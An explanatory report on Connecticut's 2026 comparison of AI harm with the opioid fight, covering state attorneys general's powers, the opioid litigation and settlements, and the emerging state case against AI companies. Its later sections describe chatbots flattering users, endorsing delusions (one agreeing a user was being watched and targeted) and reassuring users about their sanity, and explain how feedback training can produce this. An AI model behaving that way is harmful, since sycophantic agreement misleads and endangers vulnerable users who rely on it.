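# Connecticut's 2026 comparison of AI harm with the opioid fight, and what it implies for state lawsuits against AI companies

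## What Connecticut's attorney general said, and what a state attorney general can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states, and can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Attorneys general have used these powers against tobacco companies, against companies that made and distributed opioids (addictive painkillers such as oxycodone), and more recently against social media companies. In February 2026 William Tong, the attorney general of Connecticut, called harm from artificial intelligence (AI) and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time". Reuters reported him as saying that it was shaping up to be a bigger battle than the one over opioids.

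The comparison matters because the states sued the opioid industry and obtained billions of dollars and limits on how the companies could do business. If harm from AI is a fight of the same kind, the states might sue AI companies in the same way. People disagree about whether they should, because they disagree about how much harm there is, which legal claims fit it, and how much a lawsuit can change. Tong's remark was too short to address any of this, and its exact wording limits what anyone can conclude from it.

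### The interview of 17 February 2026

Tong spoke in a joint interview with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) is mostly about Bonta and mentions Tong only in its two-sentence final paragraph. That paragraph quotes him twice: "the consumer protection fight of our time" and "This affects all of our children." The opioid comparison appears between these quotes without quotation marks, so it is the reporters' paraphrase. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard also ran the Reuters story, with the comparison again paraphrased. Tong's exact words about opioids, and any qualifications he made, are therefore not on the public record.

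In the paraphrase, Tong compared the size of two fights. He grouped AI with social media and did not assess it separately. Nothing in the wording suggests that chatbots affect people as drugs do, and he announced no lawsuit. "Bigger" could refer to the number of people affected, the number of companies, the money or the years of work. The sentence about children may point to the number of people affected, but that is a guess.

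The remark is easily exaggerated when repeated. Saying that "officials" likened AI's social impact to the opioid crisis turns one speaker into several, leaves out social media, and replaces a comparison of legal fights with a comparison of harms. Other writers have kept the wording but read more into it. The Criterion AI, a company that sells expert witness services for AI litigation, reported the remark accurately on its blog, then added that the comparison was "not casual" and considered what would follow if attorneys general brought even a fraction of the energy of the opioid cases to AI. That inference may be reasonable, but it is the company's, not Tong's.

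Tong had earlier made a fuller version of this argument about social media. When Connecticut and 41 other states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023, CT Mirror quoted him describing a move from "the addiction crisis that has been driven by opioids" to a mental health and addiction crisis that targets children. In December 2025, when he began a year as president of the National Association of Attorneys General, Tong called the social media litigation "the defining fight of our time." *As Tong takes leadership of attorneys general, states confront tech on AI* (Swift, 2025) reported that he saw the coming trials of Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube as successors to the tobacco and opioid fights because all three involve addiction.

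Two months later he used almost the same phrase with AI included. He does not appear to have publicly compared AI alone with opioids. The day after the Reuters interview, he submitted testimony to the state legislature describing social media platforms as "addictive by design", which his office summarised in *Attorney General Tong Submits Testimony Supporting Legislation Combatting Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026). Addiction gives the comparison with opioids most of its force, but Tong had drawn that link for social media. The interview does not establish whether it also holds for chatbots.

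Opioids were a natural comparison for Attorney General William Tong, who had appealed a judge's approval of the bankruptcy plan of Purdue Pharma, the Connecticut company that made OxyContin. CT Mirror reported that the state would receive $300 million from a $26 billion settlement with opioid distributors. Tong claims credit in *Moving Connecticut Forward*, on his website, for more than $50 billion in recoveries from "the addiction industry". That figure presumably counts what many states obtained together.

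### What the two offices were doing at the time

Bonta said in the interview that his office was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". The program is meant to give the office its own expertise in the technology. He also said that the office was still pressing the AI company xAI over sexualised images and had told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products. Reuters gave no budget or staff numbers for the program.

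California's Senate Bill 69 gives some idea of what a full version would cost. It fits Reuters' description of an unnamed bill that would require the attorney general to set up a program of this kind. The bill would oblige the state's Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, to designate an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical staff, work with outside experts and report to the legislature each year. The department expected to need 28 staff and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025), and said that it could not carry out the bill without extra money. The bill passed the state Senate 35 to 0 but stalled in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) shows that the appropriations committee held it on 29 August 2025, with no later action. Bonta was thus going ahead without the mandate, and his program may be a good deal smaller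 than the one the bill described.

Tong's office issued one publication on AI before the interview and another after it. On 5 February Tong held a press conference with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, to preview bills on children's online safety, data privacy and chatbots. CT Mirror (2026) described Tong as visibly frustrated at times as he criticised companies that had hesitated to provide safeguards. He and Maroney focused on minors, but both said the law could also do more for adults, particularly those with mental health needs.

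On the same day, the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General released its *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026), a yearly account of how it enforces the Connecticut Data Privacy Act. Most of the report deals with data breaches and privacy notices, but in a short passage on chatbots the office disclosed that it was investigating an unnamed technology company over alleged harm to minors from the design of its chatbot platform. It wrote that companies design chatbots to maximise user retention, and that this makes the products prone to manipulation, reinforcing delusions and sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or in danger. The office cited no study or company document for this causal claim. It cited a Georgetown Law report for its figure that nearly three in four teenagers use AI chatbots. At the press conference, Maroney gave a similar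 figure, 75%, but for companion chatbots, a narrower class of product that people use as friends or partners. Neither figure measures how many teenagers were harmed.

In that passage, the office held that existing privacy and consumer statutes already apply to chatbots and that the state can enforce them. It also "strongly" believed that Connecticut needed a separate chatbot law, which is somewhat in tension with the first position. Maroney gave a reason for a separate law in the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026). He said legislators had not anticipated the harms of companion chatbots when they passed the privacy act four years earlier.

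Tong set out the first position at more length on 25 February, eight days after the interview, in a memorandum to state officials, agencies and the public. According to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum covers civil rights, privacy and data security, unfair trade practices, and antitrust law. Its central point is that a business is as responsible for what it does with AI as it would be for the same conduct without AI. For example, a landlord who screens tenants with an algorithm is still subject to housing discrimination law. Orrick's *Connecticut attorney general releases guidance on application of state and federal laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the memorandum's examples of unfair trade practices, which include using AI to misrepresent a product's qualities, write false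 reviews or set predictive prices during an emergency.

These are familiar kinds of commercial deception carried out with a new tool. They differ from the harm Tong's office had described three weeks earlier, which is closer to a chatbot encouraging a teenager's delusions. *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), from the Connecticut business association CBIA, also notes that the 11-page memorandum is neither binding nor precedential. CBIA argues from the memorandum that if existing law already gives consumers meaningful protection, further AI rules would mainly burden small employers. The legislature still passed a bill on youth social media addiction and harms from AI, as the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General announced on 1 May.

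### What a state attorney general can do

Most of Tong's power to act against an AI company under existing law comes from the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act. This consumer protection law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can enforce it. The ban is general, so it can cover products that did not exist when the legislature wrote it.

A case usually begins with a demand for information. Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026), by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the state can investigate a possible violation by demanding documents and records, compelling testimony and entering business premises. It can do this before filing a lawsuit. These powers matter a great deal with technology companies, because the best evidence of what a company knew about its product tends to be inside the company. In California, for example, Attorney General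 Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, in late September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November.

Connecticut's privacy act gives the attorney general another source of documents. A company that offers an online service to minors must assess whether the service poses a heightened risk of harm to them, make a plan to reduce any such risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. In the first year after the act's provisions on minors were expanded, the attorney general's office issued only two notices of violation under them. It relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and could not be seen by looking at a website.

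If the evidence is good enough, the attorney general can sue. Consumers can also sue under the Unfair Trade Practices Act, but only if they have suffered a measurable loss of money or property. That seems to exclude many complaints about chatbots, where the injury is to someone's mind or safety. The attorney general can instead seek a civil penalty, which is paid to the state for each violation of a statute, without proving anyone's loss. The maximum in Connecticut is $5,000 per violation, according to Privacy World. The total depends on how a court counts violations. A misleading safety claim could bring a penalty of up to $5,000 if it counts as one violation, or up to $50 million if it counts as a separate violation for each of 10,000 users who relied on it.

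Legislatures can also attach new duties to the old statute. Connecticut did this in 2026 for software that employers use in decisions about workers. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), a breach of those provisions counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, with the same $5,000 maximum, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

Besides money, an attorney general can ask for an injunction, a court order requiring a company to change its practices. Such requirements in a judgment or settlement are called injunctive terms. Many cases never reach a judge because the company agrees to terms first. Tong's office resolved its first case under the privacy act this way, against the ticket seller TicketNetwork. In November 2023 the office warned the company that its privacy notice was close to unreadable and that its tools for exercising data rights did not work. The law allowed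 60 days to fix these problems, but TicketNetwork took until December 2024. It paid $85,000 and agreed to review the notice every year and report to the office on customers' requests about their data. With a chatbot, injunctive terms could in principle require changes to the product's design.

A single state has limited leverage against a company that operates nationally, so attorneys general often work together. In a multistate action, several of them jointly conduct an investigation, suit or settlement. In the 2023 litigation against Meta, for example, 33 states joined one federal lawsuit and nine more sued in their own state courts. Attorneys general can also cooperate without suing. In December 2025, Tong and 41 others wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, asking for safety testing of chatbots, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. "Big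 Tech needs to answer for the harm they have already caused," Tong said in a statement from his office. The letter isn't legally binding, but the companies can see from it how many states might sue.

A national case can bring a state far more money than ordinary enforcement. In 2025 Connecticut concluded five settlements over data breaches, one of them jointly with New York and California, and CT Mirror put its total receipts from them at a little over $750,000. Connecticut's share of the settlement with the opioid distributors was about 400 times as large.

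## How the states sued over opioids and what they obtained

The states first sued over opioids in 2001, and for more than a decade they obtained very little. West Virginia brought the first case, against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, alleging that the company had used deceptive and coercive practices to gain an illegal monopoly in pain medication. Purdue settled three years later for $10 million, according to Mountain State Spotlight's *Purdue Pharma to plead guilty to criminal charges in $8 billion settlement* (2020). Private lawyers who had worked for the state received $3.3 million of that.

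Connecticut took part in the next attempt, joining 25 other states and the District of Columbia in a $19.5 million settlement with Purdue in May 2007. They had accused the company of encouraging doctors to prescribe OxyContin for unapproved uses and of failing to adequately disclose the risk of addiction. Purdue admitted no wrongdoing but accepted injunctive terms. According to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $19.5 Million Settlement Over OxyContin* (2007), the company had to run a program to identify doctors who overprescribed, train its sales staff in it, and stop basing their bonuses solely on how much OxyContin their doctors prescribed. Connecticut's share was $719,500, according to The Newtown Bee's *OxyContin Settlement Will Help Fund Prescription Monitoring*. The state collected about the same amount from data breach settlements in 2025.

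Two days later an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to the federal felony of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud, and three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Together they agreed to pay $634.5 million, most of it to the federal government. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007) summarises the statement of facts filed with the court, which drew on Purdue's records. Purdue had learned from market research that the drug's biggest drawback was its potential for abuse, yet supervisors trained sales staff to tell doctors that it was less addictive than other painkillers. A review in early 2001 found possible withdrawal symptoms in 11 patients from a study that Purdue was using to promote the drug. Staff decided not to write up the findings because doing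 so might "add to the current negative press."

The 2007 cases had many of the features of the later litigation, including a multistate action, internal documents and limits on marketing. Connecticut sued Purdue again under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The *Amended Complaint* (2019) alleged deceptive practices "from June of 2007 to the present," a period that starts the month after the settlement.

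### Thousands of lawsuits

The second wave started with local governments. Chicago and two California counties sued several opioid makers in 2014, and Mississippi followed in December 2015. West Virginia had already sued, according to Our Tupelo's *Attorney General Lynn Fitch says Mississippi filed the first opioid manufacturer lawsuit*, although Mississippi's current attorney general has called the 2015 suit the first by a state. In 2016 a group of attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Purdue. By the time Terry wrote *The Opioid Litigation Unicorn*, more than forty attorneys general were investigating or suing opioid companies.

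The suits proceeded on two tracks. In December 2017 a panel of federal judges sent the cases in federal court, most of them from cities, counties and tribes, to Judge Dan Polster in Ohio for multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles similar suits until trial. The attorneys general mostly sued in their own state courts, as Connecticut did when it sued Purdue in Connecticut Superior Court. No single judge was in charge of these state cases, as Opioid Settlement Tracker explains.

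Polster wanted a settlement early. He opened his first meeting with the lawyers by talking about how many people were dying (McCollum, 2019). Formally, a judge in his position has authority only over the pretrial stages. In *MDL Revolution*, Gluck and Burch (2021) argue that judges in such cases stretch procedure to reach national settlements, and put that goal ahead of state law, transparency and the chance of appeal. Some of the defendants, including distributors and pharmacies, made a similar complaint in a *Motion to Disqualify* (2019) Polster, but he stayed on the case.

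The hardest problem was that several governments sought damages for the same harm. Emory Law's *Opioid crisis litigation in America* quotes a lawyer, Geller, who pointed out that anyone who lives in Fort Lauderdale also lives in Broward County, and the city and county were both plaintiffs. Purdue's lawyer Sheila Birnbaum said she had never seen attorneys general and local governments all seek damages in one dispute, and warned of "double and triple recovery for the same thing." The attorneys general also objected. They had led the tobacco litigation of the 1990s and insisted that the opioid claims belonged to the states, according to *Hypothesizing a Small Opioid MDL Settlement*, a law review article that sides with the localities.

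A deal with a state was worth little to the companies if the state's cities and counties could go on suing, so the national settlements had to include local governments. Under the largest settlement, a state receives its full share only if its localities also give up their claims or the state bars them from suing. About 9,300 local governments joined the later settlement with Purdue, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

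### Why the companies settled

The governments sued companies at every stage of an opioid pill's path to the patient. They accused manufacturers of misleading doctors about addiction, distributors of shipping suspiciously large orders, and pharmacies of filling prescriptions without proper checks. They also pursued McKinsey, a consulting firm that had advised opioid makers on sales. Suing the whole chain brought in companies much larger than Purdue, so the states could still recover a great deal of money after Purdue went bankrupt.

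Federal data showed which companies had supplied which places. Without such records, a county would have had trouble connecting a particular distributor to its overdoses. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps a database of shipments of controlled drugs, and Polster ordered it to give the plaintiffs access. According to Neural IT's *Judge Polster overseeing opioid litigation orders DEA divulge data*, a digest by a litigation services vendor, the plaintiffs wanted the data to identify companies to sue and to work out how to divide any damages. Polster kept the figures from the public until an appeals court overturned his secrecy orders.

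Internal documents showed what the companies had known. In the first year and a half of its bankruptcy, Purdue gave its creditors about 100 million pages, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation* (2025). These included everything it had already produced in the federal litigation and millions of pages it had given to the Department of Justice. Few counties could have paid lawyers to review that much material. Many local governments and some states hired private firms that work for a share of whatever the client recovers. Some of these firms may have had outside financing, since Polster ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to disclose anyone who was funding the cases and stood to gain from a settlement.

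Trial dates put more pressure on defendants to settle. Polster and the lawyers chose a few cases for bellwether trials, early trials of representative cases that help both sides judge what the rest are worth. In August 2020 he let two Ohio counties proceed against pharmacy chains, according to Law360's *In Re: National Prescription Opiate Litigation*. The counties claimed that the chains had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, in this case public health. A jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable in November 2021, and within about 13 months all three had agreed to national settlements. Ohio's supreme court later rejected the legal basis of the verdict. Smaller defendants also settled shortly before trial. The drug maker Endo agreed to pay San Francisco $10 million over ten years just days before its bellwether trial, Law360 reported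 in April 2022.

### The main settlements

The largest settlement came in July 2021, with Johnson & Johnson and the three companies that distribute most medicines in the United States: McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen. *From Tobacco to Opioids, Oil, and Social Media* (2021), by the law firm Troutman Pepper, compared it with the 1998 tobacco settlement, the largest in US history. The table gives the maximum sums, most of which also appear in *Opiod and Addiction Industry* on William Tong's campaign website.

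| Companies | Announced | Maximum sum | Payment period | Main changes in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health, AmerisourceBergen | July 2021 | $21 billion | 18 years | Share data on pharmacies' orders through an independent clearinghouse; stop suspicious shipments |
| Johnson & Johnson | July 2021 | $5 billion | 9 years | Stop selling opioids and lobbying on them |
| Teva | July 2022 | $4.25 billion | 13 years | Stop promoting opioids |
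| Allergan | July 2022 | $2.37 billion | 7 years | Stop selling opioids |
| Walmart | November 2022 | $3.1 billion | Mostly the first year | Check for and refuse suspicious prescriptions |
| CVS | December 2022 | $5 billion | 10 years | Same as Walmart |
| Walgreens | December 2022 | $5.7 billion | 15 years | Same as Walmart |
| Purdue and the Sackler family | January 2025 | $7.4 billion | 15 years | Purdue dissolves; the family leaves the US opioid business |

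The clearinghouse is probably the most interesting of the conduct terms. Before it existed, a pharmacy could split a suspiciously large order among three distributors, each of which saw only its own part. The clearinghouse combines the distributors' data and also gives it to state regulators. In 2007, by contrast, the states had mostly asked Purdue to watch its own salespeople and the doctors they visited.

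William Tong also lists deals with McKinsey ($573 million), Mallinckrodt ($1.6 billion), Endo (up to $450 million) and eight smaller drug makers ($720 million). These bring the total to about $57 billion, close to the most recent official figure of more than $58 billion in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul's $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement with Purdue Goes in Effect* (2026). Tong's usual figure of more than $50 billion is on the low side. About 70% of the money comes from Johnson & Johnson, the distributors and the three pharmacy chains, and roughly an eighth comes from Purdue and its owners.

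The companies have promised these totals but will pay much of the money in the 2030s. Some of it depends on how many local governments take part, and some on whether a company stays solvent. Mallinckrodt, for example, went bankrupt after agreeing to its $1.6 billion settlement framework.

### The Purdue bankruptcy

Purdue's case took the longest, largely because so much of the money had left the company. Thousands of lawsuits followed the 2007 guilty plea, and the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, feared that they would eventually reach the family. The family began what the Supreme Court later described as a "milking program," withdrawing about $11 billion, according to Law Week Colorado. Connecticut's 2019 suit named both the company and individual Sacklers. Later that year the state added a claim that the family had moved hundreds of millions of dollars out of Purdue to protect it from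 lawsuits.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, with about 2,600 lawsuits pending against it. By then, 27 states had signed the outline of a deal under which the Sacklers would give up the company, sell their foreign drug businesses and pay $3 billion. The filing stopped the suits against Purdue. The court also temporarily blocked suits against the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. Davis Polk was Purdue's lead counsel and had obtained the order.

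In 2020, during the bankruptcy, Purdue agreed to plead guilty to three federal felonies in a settlement that the Department of Justice valued at $8.3 billion. Tong called the settlement "unacceptable," according to Connecticut Public's *AG William Tong* (2020). The government did not try to collect the full amount, which a bankrupt company could never have paid. The settlement included a $2 billion forfeiture, but the government agreed to credit Purdue with up to $1.775 billion for money that went to state, local and tribal governments. That left as little as $225 million of the forfeiture for the federal government to collect and gave the other creditors a reason to settle.

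#### The first plan and Connecticut's opposition

Mediation raised the Sacklers' contribution to $4.275 billion, and bankruptcy judge Robert Drain approved the first plan in September 2021. Purdue Pharma reported that more than 95% of voting creditors supported it, along with attorneys general from 43 states and territories. In return, the plan would have protected the Sacklers from opioid lawsuits, including suits by people and governments that had not agreed to give up their claims. Lawyers call this a nonconsensual third-party release. The Sacklers would have received protection similar to a bankrupt debtor's without putting their assets before the court, as a debtor normally does.

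Connecticut, seven other states and the District of Columbia appealed. So did the United States Trustee, the part of the Department of Justice that oversees bankruptcy cases. They argued that a bankruptcy court has no power to make states give up claims against people who are not bankrupt. A federal district court agreed in December 2021 and threw out the plan.

The states that had objected then had leverage in new talks in 2022. The Sacklers agreed to pay $1.175 billion to $1.675 billion more, for a total of $5.5 billion to $6 billion, and to face victims at a public hearing. In exchange, Connecticut and the other objecting states dropped their opposition. An appeals court restored the plan, with the higher payment, in May 2023. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, the United States Trustee, which had not joined the deal, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the plan.

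#### The Supreme Court's decision

The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against Purdue's bankruptcy plan in June 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Thomas, Alito, Barrett and Jackson. Purdue had relied on a catchall provision at the end of the bankruptcy code's list of what a plan may contain. Gorsuch concluded that the code's text does not allow a court to release someone who is not bankrupt from claims without the claimants' consent, SCOTUSblog reported.

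Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, wrote that the decision deprived opioid victims of money they had "finally secured after years of litigation," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court upsets $10-billion opioid settlement because it shields the Sacklers* (2024). His warning was reasonable, because if everyone sued the Sacklers separately, the first to win might take most of what the family could pay. The Sacklers later made a larger offer, and Tong's office has since said that the ruling put the states "in an even stronger position." That is true of the total amount, but the ruling also undid a settlement Tong had helped negotiate, and victims waited almost two more years for any money.

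#### The second plan

The states and the Sacklers announced a new agreement in January 2025, and attorneys general from all 55 eligible states and territories signed it. Judge Sean Lane approved the plan that November, with more than 99% of voting creditors in favour. The Sacklers pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, and Purdue adds about $900 million. The usual total of $7.4 billion excludes up to $500 million that depends on the sale of the family's foreign businesses.

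The new plan deals with the Supreme Court's objection by making the release voluntary. Creditors who give up the right to sue the Sacklers receive payments from two pools of money, while those who keep it receive a payment from only one. If the Sacklers have to defend such suits, they can subtract certain legal costs from what they owe under the settlement, so the other creditors bear part of the cost.

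Most of the money goes to state and local governments. Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, or about 12% of the total. A person who can prove a prescription for Purdue's opioids will probably receive $8,000 to $16,000 before legal fees, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement*. Some victims told the court that only individuals should be paid. Others tried to delay the plan, but Judge Lane refused in February 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *Purdue Pharma Judge Declines To Stay Chapter 11 Plan*).

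The plan took effect on 1 May 2026, and Purdue ceased to exist. The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion that day and Purdue about $900 million. The Sacklers owe about $500 million more in May 2027, about $500 million in May 2028 and about $400 million in May 2029, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). These payments come to about $3.8 billion, just over half of the settlement, and the rest will arrive more slowly. The settlement also requires Purdue and the Sacklers to make more than 30 million documents public.

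OxyContin is still on the market. Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by an independent foundation, took over Purdue's drug business. Knoa may not market opioids, and an outside monitor checks its conduct. It has to use its proceeds to address the opioid crisis, for example by developing medicines that reverse overdoses. In July 2026 Knoa appointed Michael Goettler as its chief executive (Knoa Pharma, 2026).

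The releases have already led to a new dispute. On 2 July one branch of the Sackler family asked Lane to make Joseph Reyna withdraw a lawsuit he had filed in Texas without a lawyer. The family argued that the plan prohibits the suit, according to Debtwire's *Sackler family moves to enjoin Purdue Pharma-related litigation*. The main settlement does not depend on the outcome, but the case may help establish who can still sue the Sacklers.

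### How the money reaches Connecticut

A national settlement divides money first among the states and then within each state. For the settlement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson, the states agreed on a formula that combines population with measures of harm, such as overdose deaths and the quantity of opioids shipped. Connecticut has about 1.1% of the US population and receives roughly $300 million, or 1.15% of the total. Its share from CVS and Walgreens is similar, about $127 million of $10.7 billion.

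A state's share can also be out of proportion to its population. The Purdue settlement gives Connecticut $64 million, or about $18 per resident. California expects more than $440 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family* (2026). That is about $11 per resident.

Connecticut's state government receives 85% of the money, and its cities and towns share the other 15%. A state law, Public Act 22-48, set up the process for spending the state's part. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement Following Bankruptcy Court Confirmation* (2025), an advisory committee of health professionals, people with experience of addiction, and state and local officials decides how to allocate it. The law also provides for a fund for victims and their families, and Attorney General Tong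 wants a significant part of the early Purdue payments to go there. Connecticut expects about $600 million in total from opioid settlements.

Connecticut's resistance to the first Purdue plan raised the national total, but its effect on the state's own share is less clear. The 2022 deal would have paid Connecticut up to $95 million, according to an earlier account by William Tong. The final deal pays the state about a third less, although the national total is $1.4 billion higher. This is possibly because the nine governments that negotiated the 2022 increase could ask for their own extra money, while the 15 states that led the later talks needed terms that the remaining states would also sign. Faster payment makes up for part of the difference. Connecticut will receive its money over 8 years instead of 18, with nearly $16 million in the first year, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's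 *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family to Pay* (2025). When the plan took effect in May 2026, Tong's office expected the first payment that fall, after the remaining state court proceedings ended.

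## The case for suing AI companies as the states sued opioid makers

The opioid litigation gave the states a way to take on a whole industry. The comparison with AI depends on how the companies behaved, so people who want the states to use the same approach against AI companies do not have to show that a chatbot acts on the brain as an opioid does. Ted Mermin, who directs a consumer law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about tobacco in The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). AI has nothing to do with tobacco, he said, "but the law is built by analogy."

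No official seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Attorneys general and lawyers for injured families have each made parts of it, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. AI companies sell chatbots to the whole public, including children, and describe them as safe.
2. The companies know from their own data and staff that chatbots harm some users.
3. Sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling make users dependent, and the companies profit from this.
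4. Federal regulators have not dealt with the problem.
5. Consumer protection law already forbids this conduct, so the states can sue now.

Families can sue too, and many have. Matthew Bergman, who represents some of them, thinks family and state lawsuits complement each other. He said in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, a June 2026 news report, that an attorney general can act "in the interests of the population in general," while his firm represents particular people who were badly hurt. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* uses the national opioid litigation as a model of how such cases can grow from individual wrongful death suits to class actions, multidistrict litigation and suits on behalf of cities.

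### The December 2025 letter

State attorneys general (2025) made most of this argument in a letter of 9 December to 13 companies. The recipients included the largest developers and smaller makers of companion chatbots, such as Character Technologies, Chai AI and Replika. Tong was one of 42 signatories from states and territories, but Bonta did not sign. Two Republicans, from Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and two Democrats, from New Jersey and Massachusetts, led the group.

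The letter followed a warning in August 2025, when 44 attorneys general told 12 AI companies that they would use "every facet" of their authority to protect children, according to *State AGs Again Urge Action to Protect Kids* (2025). On 8 December, social media safety campaigners urged a conference of attorneys general to take up chatbots as well, as Hughes and Swift (2025) reported in *Advocates tell US state AGs the next frontier in addictive harms*.

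The December letter covers adults as well as children, and addresses two kinds of output, sycophantic and delusional. It defines "delusional" outputs as those that are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot presents itself as human. This definition would cover any factual mistake, which makes some of the demands hard to apply.

The attorneys general linked chatbots to six deaths, and to cases of domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalisation for psychosis. Two of the deaths were in Greenwich, Connecticut, where Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her family has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Inside Investigator, they allege that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that people were watching him and trying to kill him. In other cases, chatbots reassured users about their sanity, with one writing, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy.'"

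Most of these examples came from news reports. Most of the examples involving children came from a single report on Character.AI by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group. The attorneys general wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints but did not give a number. This evidence is enough to justify an investigation, but it gives little idea of how common such incidents are.

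The attorneys general also explained how training can lead a chatbot to endorse a user's delusions. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. People often like answers that agree with them, so a company that gives too much weight to a thumbs-up button can end up with a model that agrees even with delusions. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's acknowledgement in May 2025 that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

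They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. The companies would test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and let outside researchers evaluate the models and publish the results. They would keep a warning permanently on the screen where people type, notify users exposed to potentially harmful outputs, and recall any model they could not fix. They would also keep revenue decisions separate from safety decisions, and judge their leaders on safety as well as growth. This last demand resembles the 2007 settlement that stopped Purdue from basing sales bonuses solely on prescriptions. The demand for recalls is closer to the later settlements under which Johnson & Johnson and Allergan stopped selling opioids.

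OpenAI told The Epoch Times that it shared the attorneys general's concerns and was training ChatGPT to respond better to signs of distress. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not responded when Friedman (2025) published *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. None of the 13 companies appears to have published a formal reply to the demands.

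Some products have changed in ways the attorneys general wanted. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger safeguards, in August 2026. By then OpenAI also faced a multistate investigation and a lawsuit from Florida, so it is hard to tell what effect the letter had. Bonta does not think fixing a product settles the matter. Speaking of xAI, he told Reuters that stopping does not mean "you get a pass on what you did." At least six of the letter's signatories have since sued OpenAI.

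### How closely the argument matches the opioid cases

The accusation about safety claims closely matches the opioid cases, since Purdue misled doctors about how addictive OxyContin was. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app. AI companies speak to users directly, with no doctor in between, so it may be easier to show that a misleading claim reached the person it harmed.

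However, Purdue's claim was specific enough to check against its own research. The states also accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable," which is a much vaguer claim. OpenAI also qualifies its claims. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company responded to the October suits by saying that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep adding safeguards.

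What the AI companies knew is less certain. Purdue's 2007 guilty plea put internal evidence on the record, and lawyers for injured families expect to find comparable evidence at OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. His parents expect to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o, the model he used, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). "They prioritized market share over safety," said Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer.

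If the documents support this, the resemblance to Purdue will be strong. For now it is an allegation, and some of the best evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from its own publications, such as its statement on sycophancy. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* cites a November 2025 Wired report that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts or plans each week. Such a figure can only come from OpenAI's records, so it shows that the company knew many of its users were in distress, but not that ChatGPT had made them worse.

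The states are now looking for the internal evidence. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) put at 42 attorneys general. The subpoena covers user engagement and retention, health data, and the company's activities related to minors and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

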